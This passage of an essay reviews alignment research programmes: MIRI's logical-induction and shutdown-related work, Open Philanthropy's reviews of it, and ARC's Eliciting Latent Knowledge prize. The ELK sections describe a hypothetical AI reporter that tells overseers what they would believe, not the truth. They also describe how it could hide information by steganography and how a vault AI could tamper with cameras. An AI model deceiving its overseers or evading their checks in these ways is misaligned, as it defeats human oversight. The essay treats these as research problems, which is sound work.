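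Academics took up error tolerance more readily than logical uncertainty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at UC Berkeley modelled an off switch as a game between a person and a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They found that a robot unsure of what the person wants can have a reason to let the person switch it off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. Both papers address questions from MIRI's list, but this work can't be credited to the agenda alone, because Russell had been writing about AI systems with the wrong objectives since 2014.

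Logical uncertainty had potential recruits too. One outside reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was already studying how to make good decisions with limited computing power. The reviewer was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" but found MIRI's version of the problem less interesting, and might have collaborated if the list had been written around the reviewer's own question.

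MIRI's way of communicating may also have put people off. Open Philanthropy thought it was idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a sympathetic donor judged MIRI's work "quite far from optimised" for building an academic field.

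### From logical uncertainty to logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein introduced logical uncertainty with the example of a box containing an elaborate machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. An observer may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will take, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

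The same difficulty arises in pure mathematics. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and a reasonable person would put the chance that it is 7 at about one in ten. But the definition of π determines the digit, so standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1.

The agenda asked two questions about this:

1. How can a reasoner with limited powers of deduction approximate a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories of logic?
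2. What is a "satisfactory" set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that such a reasoner could approximate?

Soares and Fallenstein did not define "satisfactory", so a solver had to propose a standard as well as meet it. They said it was not yet clear which properties were desirable, or even possible. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had already defined one attractive set of starting probabilities, but Sawin and Demski had shown that no program could approximate it.

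Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI first approached the problem from two directions. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations. For instance, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often a digit of π has been 7 so far. The simple ways of achieving each aim seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and four co-authors released in September 2016.

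They treated probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, a share in a sentence φ costs Pₙ(φ), which lies between $0 and $1. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a separate program proves theorems and adds them to a growing list, Dₙ. A trader is a program that sees the prices and places orders, and it counts as efficiently computable if it can write its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. If it buys Tᵢ(φ) shares in φ on day i, with a negative number for a sale, its profit by day n is

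Vₙ(W) = Σ_{i≤n} Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

Here W is a possible world, which assigns 1 to each true sentence and 0 to each false one. Many sentences are still undecided on day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the profit in every world that Dₙ has not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these profits, taken over all days and all such worlds, are bounded below but not above. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

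The π example shows why this forces the prices to be sensible. There are ten possible sentences about the value of a given digit, one for each value from 0 to 9. If their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can collect that amount by selling one share in each. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the market made this mistake for one digit after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

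Statistical patterns work in a similar way. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for an endless series of distant digits, and a tenth of them turn out to be 7. A trader that sells 1,000 such shares collects $300 and pays out about $100. It can cap its possible losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones. The price must therefore approach ten cents, unless the digits contain a pattern that an efficient trader could use to do better.

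Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can generate prices that meet the criterion, and they derived many consequences from it. The price of every sentence settles to a limit, and these limits form a consistent probability distribution over complete theories, which answers the agenda's first question. A market that starts without the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, still gives all of them together a positive probability. Earlier methods that treated these infinitely many axioms as independent gave the whole set a probability of zero. If an efficient program prints an endless series of theorems, the market's prices for new ones approach $1, even if their proofs arrive much later.

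The program is far too slow to run. It combines more and more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader can't make a significant profit. Such prices exist because each trader has to adjust its orders smoothly as prices change, but the program finds them by brute force. To stop traders from betting more than they can afford, it also checks their possible losses in every world not yet ruled out. If 300 unrelated sentences are undecided, there are 2^300 such worlds, about 10^90.

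Even a faster program would have guarantees only about the long run. There is no general way to calculate how long a price will take to settle, so someone who has to act on day 1,000 doesn't know how good that day's prices are. An outside reviewer had suspected the same problem in "Inductive Coherence", whose algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. MIRI considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress, because earlier accounts of ideal reasoning were uncomputable.

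Logical induction closely fits what MIRI had asked for. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares 2015) gave as an example of clear progress a formal solution to a problem that nobody could yet solve "even given unlimited computational resources". If MIRI had asked for probabilities that a laptop could compute in a day, the answer would have looked very different, and perhaps nobody would have found one.

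Later work has used logical induction mainly to study agents that make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer replaced traders with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Their rational agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised rewards. They used this to work out which strategies such agents can settle on when playing against each other. Conitzer is an established computer scientist, so this is some evidence that the idea reached people outside MIRI. But the work is still theory about idealised agents. Before logical induction could change a step in a safety case, someone would have to show that a real system's judgments come close to meeting the criterion in the time available, and the theorems provide no way to check that.

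### Reflective oracles

Another of MIRI's results concerns agents that try to predict one another. A reasoner that learns from experience should include the truth among the possibilities it considers. In a game, the truth includes the other players, who are reasoning about the reasoner. But an agent that works out the best reply to every strategy on some list usually ends up with a strategy too complicated to be on that list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

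Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with such loops. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program could contradict any fixed answer by asking whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed.

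In 2016 Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, used these oracles with Taylor and Fallenstein to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies. Leike later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, though he might well have moved into alignment without MIRI's list. As with logical induction, no one could run the solution. A program can approach the oracle's answers but can't determine when it has reached them.

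### How Open Philanthropy judged the work

Open Philanthropy put a lot of work into assessing the agenda. In 2016 it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferring work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Kumar and Fallenstein's paper. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, who later founded ARC, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

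Logical induction was the only result that no outsider reviewed. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". It compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies the most capable AI systems, which makes this objection look stronger.

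The individual reviews show how hard the papers were to judge. One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps in the main proof and thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and perhaps a month or two to write them up correctly. Another thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The two reviewers also disagreed about whether anyone else had studied learning with unbounded delays. The first reviewer also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about reasoning with too little computing power.

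An adviser raised a more basic objection to "Inductive Coherence". The paper guarantees that a reasoner will eventually exploit certain patterns, which makes the reasoner stronger but not necessarily safer. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is suitably unsure. Meeting the paper's standard, meanwhile, does not prevent a system from assigning certainty to something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. The adviser would rather have known whether a particular system, stopped at a particular time, was behaving reasonably.

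Kumar and Fallenstein's paper did much better. Its outside reviewer called the result an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The paper built on an existing system, addressed a recognised question in its field, and contained very little about AI safety. This suggests that MIRI could impress an outside specialist when it worked on established problems in that specialist's field, though one favourable review is weak evidence. An adviser who admired the technical work still doubted that the problem would ever arise for real AI systems, which would probably rely more on heuristics than on proofs.

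### MIRI's replies

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It disagreed with the reviewers mainly about significance. The two logical-uncertainty papers had led directly to logical induction, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction.

Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. He expected most outsiders to be lukewarm, and he was largely right. But he gave Kumar and Fallenstein's paper only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict from an outside reviewer, and he would have been surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. After an outside reviewer questioned the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence", he accepted that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. He had also offered the grain of truth paper, which he thought more likely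 to impress outsiders, but it was not among the five results Open Philanthropy considered.

Soares traced the disagreement to two questions that the papers did not address. Compared with the advisers, he thought that aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people build first. Someone who disagrees with him on both points could accept all the theorems in the papers and still see little reason to fund the work.

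Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued in comments written before the reviews that difficult proofs were the wrong thing to look for. He thought useful safety techniques would probably have simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This is plausible, since good definitions often look obvious afterwards. But such simplicity makes the work very hard for an outsider to evaluate, because a paper that looks unimpressive may or may not contain a deep simplification. Soares hoped that a record of solved and unsolved problems would eventually make the judgment easier.

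### What the reviews did to MIRI's funding

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have covered much of MIRI's funding gap. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. Its reasons included uncertainty about the assessment, the value of having more people with unusual views in the field, and MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

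A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing with an interest in AI safety who was as excited about MIRI's research. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the area. Its technical advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

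The grant was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, partly for workshops for computer scientists, a summer fellowship and internships. The agenda thus eventually helped MIRI raise millions of dollars, although it offered no money to outside theorists.

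A funder looking for a small chance of a very large benefit could reasonably give one expert's enthusiasm this much weight, but doing so made the outcome depend heavily on who happened to read the paper. Anyone setting up a similar review would do well to wait until the strongest result is ready for outsiders to read.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had started to diversify its research before the first grant. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed eight problems about systems closer to existing machine learning, such as how to make a system pursue a goal with few side effects. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into a new, more engineering-heavy research programme. At the end of 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

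MIRI (2024) says it began withdrawing from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved into public communication and governance research in 2023. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgment weakens one of the original reasons for asking the 2014 questions, which was that theorists could start early and finish before anyone built the machines. It does not show that the questions were bad, because it was about the whole field and the speed of AI progress.

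In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team, which had worked on the agenda, "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. MIRI had nonetheless closed the team in 2024, as Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Garrabrant and others left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers.

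By March 2026, according to a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, MIRI was trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through discussions with policymakers. That October, MIRI's updates page featured a memo on China's statements about AI governance and a new channel for AI news. Demski has continued to work on a question close to Vingean reflection: when an agent should trust the later versions of itself that its actions create. An earlier paper of his treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects were certain, but his 2025 paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Grants and donations paid for this research in 2025 and 2026, and the *Understanding Trust Project Update* invites donations for 2027.

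## A prize judged by counterexamples: eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 ARC, which Paul Christiano had started about a year before, published a much narrower question than any on MIRI's list. ARC asked how to train one kind of neural network to answer simple questions honestly, using gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a network's errors through small adjustments.

### The diamond and the camera

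In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so an AI does. The AI's main part is a predictor, which takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and produces a video of what the camera would show afterwards. People judge some of these videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would like.

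People can follow some of the action sequences, such as opening a trap door under a robber, but many are too complicated. One of those might let the robber leave with the diamond while a picture of it hangs in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have produced it unless its internal state represented the tampering in some way.

Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and because people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it. They would rather question the AI directly, so they attach a second output to the predictor. This output, called the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"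 People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that the reporter still answers truthfully on harder scenes.

### Why the training data can't tell honesty from imitation

Write z for the predictor's internal state and v for the video it predicts. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce:

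- The direct translator converts z into terms a person would use. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. Call its answer T(z).
- The human simulator starts from the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Call its answer H(v).

The correct answers in the training data come from people who watched the videos, so each one equals H(v). In scenes that people understand, T(z) equals H(v), so neither reporter makes any errors and gradient descent could settle on either.

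Human mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong. The simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator answers those 20 correctly and is marked wrong. The two reporters also disagree when a robber has fooled the camera, since T(z) is then "no" and H(v) is "yes". A correct label for such a scene would favour the translator, but the training data contain none, because the people labelling it would be fooled too.

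Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of getting better training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scenes. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the attack, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would be right about every scene that a human operator could create, but wrong about an attack based on physics that no human knows.

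AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that training such assistants would take too much computation. They compare AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with an imaginary system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. They wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor, so they counted this proposal as a failure as well.

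That left regularisers, extra terms in the training objective that could favour the translator even where both reporters give the same answers. The simplest ones penalise a reporter for being complicated or slow. They fail if the predictor's model of the world is so large and so unlike a person's that simulating the person is simpler or faster than translating it.

### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe this way of working as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a possible world and a dishonest reporter that the strategy could produce in it. The builder may object that the world is implausible or inconsistent. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely, but does have to describe a clear failure, in which the reporter understands the question and has the information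 to answer it correctly, yet gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete.

In January and February 2022, ARC held a contest in which other people could play the builder. ARC listed nine features of a world in which eliciting latent knowledge looked especially hard. In such a world, for example, some plans lead to tampering that looks innocent to people and that they cannot uncover afterwards. To force a new counterexample and so win a prize, entrants had to submit a proposal that worked in a world with all nine features, or explain why some of the features were impossible or incompatible. Entries also had to survive any counterexample ARC had already posted during the contest.

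ARC made it easy to take part. People could ask questions, however basic, and could email an outline to find out whether the idea might qualify. But ARC said in its early announcement that the contest might end before the planned date, and one reader replied that this made them much less willing to put in the time. ARC later settled on 15 February as the end date.

These rules suit a problem that nobody has stated formally. The judges only have to check whether a counterexample they already have defeats a strategy, not decide whether the strategy would work. An entrant can win even if the idea ultimately fails, which makes the contest much less daunting than a prize for a full solution. ARC also offered money for new counterexamples and for clarifying the problem.

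Under the same rules, a strategy that works for nearly every realistic AI wins nothing if it fails in one imaginary case that ARC has already described. Experiments have no obvious place either. A theorem could help, for instance by showing that two of the nine features can't occur together, but the features are described loosely, so the entrant would first have to define them. A prize is not evidence that a strategy is safe to use, because it shows only that the judges had to think of a new counterexample.

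### What ARC paid for

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that ARC evaluated 30 early proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight people, though its list of winners contains only seven names, one of them twice. Sam Marks received $20,000, and the other awards were $5,000 or $10,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

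The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals by the deadline. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was less than half the $50,000 maximum ARC had advertised.

The main reason seems to be that few submissions surprised ARC, which had reserved the largest prize for ideas it had not considered. Some contained tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already thought about, and they were more similar than it had expected. ARC credited 29 entries by name under six strategies, and 16 of those entries were versions of the same strategy.

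| Strategy | How it can fail | Entries credited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | The answers contain a hidden code | 16 |
| Penalise a reporter for using too much of the predictor's state | Working out what a person would believe takes less of the state than working out the truth | 6 |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor acquires an entirely new way of predicting | 3 |
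| Compress the state before the reporter reads it | The most efficient compression keeps only what a person would believe | 2 |
| Require similar answers about similar states | A small change in the state can stand for a large change in the world | 1 |
| Alter the state to fit a "what if" question and check that the reporter's other answers make sense | The reporter treats the alteration as a signal and simulates a person's answers to the "what if" | 1 |

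ARC's guidance probably contributed to this convergence. Every entrant had the same report, with its worked examples. ARC had also told entrants that it suspected better data would not be enough, and that it would hold proposals based only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard. All six strategies in the table depend on what happens inside the models. ARC also discussed proposals for extra sensors, training in simulations and AI assistants, but credited nobody for them. Because ARC both wrote the guidance and judged the entries, it is hard to know how much the guidance changed what people submitted and how much it only changed who won.

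Individual prizes also fit poorly with ideas that people develop together. Before the contest, ARC gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made. One of them, David Dalrymple, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of his $5,000. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

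### A reporter that helps another AI

The most popular strategy grew out of a simpler one, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the video is identical to the video of a safe diamond. The human simulator therefore gives the same answers about both scenes, while the direct translator gives different answers.

But a reporter's answers can vary without being true. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the many situations that a person who saw the video would consider possible. ARC had already described this failure, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

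The next step was to reward the reporter for useful answers. In the most common version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guess is better. Random answers should score badly, provided the second AI has too little computing power to work out the seed from them.

ARC's first counterexample was steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. Suppose there are eight ways to phrase "yes, the diamond is there". The choice among them can carry three bits of information, so 1,000 answers can carry 3,000 bits about the predictor's state. The second AI learns the code and guesses well, even though each answer still states only what a person would have believed. A reporter can also encode a message in its choice of answers to questions on which people are unsure. ARC thought channels like these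 were almost always available, and it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that they could defeat.

Many entrants anticipated this and repaired the strategy by removing the variation in phrasing or asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that a reporter could not make up each one separately.

ARC then had to find a better code. A reporter could hide its message in its choice of which complete, consistent situation to describe. A video of a vault doesn't show what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter can give any description of it. Entrants could rule out questions about the moon, but the reporter has the same freedom closer to the vault. Once a person suspects tampering, the video no longer settles what is in the room, so the reporter can choose both what is there and whether tampering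 occurred to suit its message.

It may be impossible to compute such a code efficiently. ARC could imagine cases in which it was possible, but considered this a substantial new assumption about the world, so the repaired proposals won prizes. The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 thus depended on how pessimistic ARC had to be to break an idea. This is a reasonable way to grade entries, but it is hard for an entrant to predict.

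### A reporter that changes its answers gradually

Marks was the only entrant credited for the continuity strategy. A robber could cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. Suppose the screen took one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt took half as long as the one before. The tenth would take 1/512 of a second, about two milliseconds, and fit between two frames of the video.

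A person would notice the first nine attempts and say each time that the diamond was gone, but after the tenth would say that it was safe. Hardly anything in the vault differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answer about both, while the human simulator changes its answer. A training objective could therefore penalise the reporter for giving very different answers about pairs of scenes in which the predictor's states, z and z′, are very close.

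The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text, but it may change the meaning from a safe diamond to a stolen one. An honest reporter's answer has to jump between these two states, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

One repair is to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, in which a small change in its state leads to only a small change in the video or in what happens next. But the world is not always smooth, and a slightly different push can send a ball to a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC did not know whether a suitable representation exists in general. It also had not found or seen in any entry a definition of continuity under which the translator is always smoother than the simulator.

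A mathematician could do more with this failure than with the hidden codes, because it shows fairly clearly what needs to be defined and provides two examples that any candidate definition has to handle. The contest had no next round in which to ask for that definition.

### Disputed verdicts

ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes. It had 197 proposals to read, and only two researchers when the contest began.

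One exchange after the results shows how demanding the judging was. An anonymous entrant known as P had proposed to run the reporter backwards. Instead of learning to get from the predictor's state z to an answer, a model would learn to generate the state from a question Q and an answer A. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) · P(z | Q, A).

To find out whether the diamond is there, one compares how likely the actual state would be if the answer were "yes" with how likely it would be if the answer were "no". Because the human answers are true in the training scenes, P expected the simplest generator to translate the word "diamond" directly into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A generator that allowed for everything a person might mistake for a diamond would be more complex, so a penalty on complexity would eliminate it.

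The proposal had received an honourable mention, and P argued that neither random answers nor steganography could break it. After several long replies, ARC's reviewer realised that the discussion had been about a different one of P's submissions. The reviewer agreed that this one looked more promising than the strategies that steganography defeats, and sketched a new counterexample but had not yet formalised it. In this counterexample, the generator might learn that covert tampering never occurs in training, and stop trusting the human's answer once it encountered some. Under the contest's rules, a proposal that needs a new counterexample deserves a prize, so P may have had a fair complaint.

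In *ELK proposal*, entrants who received an honourable mention also disagree with ARC, arguing that its counterexample to their group of strategies does not work against their version. Neither side can settle such a disagreement with a proof because the problem has no formal statement.

### Was the worst case the right standard?

ARC had a counterexample to every family of proposals it described, but Mark Xu, its other researcher, was still hopeful. He thought ARC's work on the problem, about nine months by then, had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a full solution in the worst case at about one in three. He said ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a basic reason no solution could exist.

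One commenter thought it was a mistake to require that a strategy succeed for every conceivable model, because this excluded the most promising approaches. Training data rarely determine what a model learns, so whether it learns the translator or the simulator must depend on something about its structure. But a strategy that has to work for every model can't assume anything about structure. The continuity entry, for example, might work on a predictor that represents the world smoothly, but it failed because ARC was free to imagine one that stores sentences.

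Christiano and colleagues had defended the worst-case standard because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also expected to learn faster from simple imaginary cases than from messy experiments. Karnofsky added that alignment theorists get so little feedback that they can easily spend years on what he called "fake progress", and that a standard that rejects an idea after one failure at least lets them find out quickly that they have failed.

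The two sides also gave different weight to practical evidence. Several entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by checking whether another AI could adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator might be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to anything. Many cryptographers consider such scrambling possible in principle. A commenter cited an estimate that scrambling even a circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers would take about 10^27 years and 20 zettabytes of memory.

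This did not persuade ARC. Suppose the simulator needs s units of computation, the translator needs t, and scrambling multiplies the simulator's computation by a constant c. The scrambled simulator still needs less computation than the translator whenever cs < t, and the breaker may imagine a world in which t is as large as necessary. The commenter accepted that this was enough under the rules, but still expected people to manage to unscramble the simulator in practice.

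A participant who later reviewed the episode would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduced the chance of disaster, and asked whether ARC would keep its worst-case standard if it believed human-level AI was two years away. That standard is easier to defend as a way for a few researchers to choose their next step than as the only test for 197 prize proposals. A second set of prizes, for strategies that work under a clearly stated assumption about the predictor, would have cost little and brought in the approaches the commenter thought ARC was missing.

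### Who the winners were

Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) says the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC was also running a hiring round in early 2022, and worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought the contest would suit newcomers because it asked for a single move in a game, with several earlier moves as examples, and there was little past research to learn first. He also warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

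Several winners were not newcomers. Abram Demski and Ramana Kumar had both already worked on MIRI's problems. Demski was credited for the "what if" strategy, and Kumar shared credit with Victoria Krakovna and Vikrant Varma for an entry in the largest family.

Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds, the kind of mathematical training such a contest might be expected to attract, but he was already close to alignment. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* notes that before joining ARC he had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He later served as ARC's executive director, and ARC now lists him as one of its five full-time researchers. If the contest helped bring him to ARC, it served part of the purpose Karnofsky described.

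Marks is the clearest case of an outside theorist. During the contest he was a doctoral student at Harvard working on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, and he received his PhD in May 2023, according to his page *Samuel Marks*. In the summer of 2022, a few months after winning, he joined MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. MATS's *Sam Marks* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors in that cohort, with the mentors coming from organisations including ARC and MIRI. Marks then took a postdoctoral position in interpretability at Northeastern University and now leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic.

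Marks still works on problems close to the one in the contest. One of the team's problems, as MATS describes it, is to detect when a language model is lying, even when its answers alone give little sign of it. Marks posted work on eliciting secret knowledge from language models in October 2025 and an evaluation of lie-detection techniques that November. If the test is whether someone still works on such problems years later, he is as good a recruit as any from the three lists. It is less certain that the contest recruited him, since he may already have been looking for a way into the field when he entered.

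Other evidence of recruitment is more anecdotal. One winner had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month and said the award made them want to try harder. The participant who reviewed the episode remembered weekend retreats devoted to the problem. They guessed that at least 100 people, and quite possibly more than 500, had engaged with it. In January 2022 they had also invited a friend to Berkeley to work on it with them. The friend stayed to learn technical alignment work and became a research resident at Anthropic.

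So the contest has a better record of finding researchers than of finding solutions, though the evidence is a few careers with no comparison group. The two best-documented winners later took different routes. Marks's team tests its methods on real language models, where a technique can be useful even if someone can imagine a model that defeats it. Hilton joined an organisation that was still looking for a theoretical answer and had made heuristic arguments central to its approach by the end of 2022.

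## Restating the problem as conjectures: ARC's work after the prize

After the contest, ARC turned to questions that theorists could state mathematically. Each left out part of what ARC had wanted from an honest reporter.

### From honest answers to explanations

In November 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on what it called "an open problem currently central" to its approach. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which give estimates without proofs. These arguments usually start by presuming that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A later ARC paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), credits Terence Tao with perhaps the closest earlier attempt. In 2012 Tao used the presumption to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

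Pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show how such an argument develops. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If a number's primality were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. But if the lower number is odd, so is the higher one, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and corrections for larger divisors bring it to about one in 145. This estimate requires no proof about such pairs, and each correction comes from noticing some structure.

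ARC wanted an algorithm that could do this for any mathematical quantity, including the behaviour of a neural network. In the vault example, the algorithm might explain why the predictor's video normally shows a safe diamond. A program could then raise an alarm if the video looked normal for some other reason, such as a picture in front of the camera.

ARC gave up a good deal here. The alarm would not answer questions, and the explanation would not have to make sense to a person, because ARC did not think it safe to assume that people could understand the dangerous parts of a network. The new question was also not yet precise. Like many of MIRI's entries, answering it required a definition, and researchers could judge a candidate algorithm partly by intuition about whether it would work on new cases. ARC suggested testing candidates on Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that compute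 with bits.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians are often confident that unproved statements are true. Most believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect someone to be able to explain why. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

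The principle is hard to test because "reason" is vague. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) points out that any proof gives a reason of some kind, while Gowers means a good one, and that it is hard to list what makes a proof good. ARC avoided the problem by treating a reason as a short string of bits that an efficient program accepts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), by ARC researcher Eric Neyman, restates the principle as the claim that any circuit with surprising behaviour has a short argument explaining it. Neyman published a fully formal version in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC had formulated it in 2023, according to the paper's forum version.

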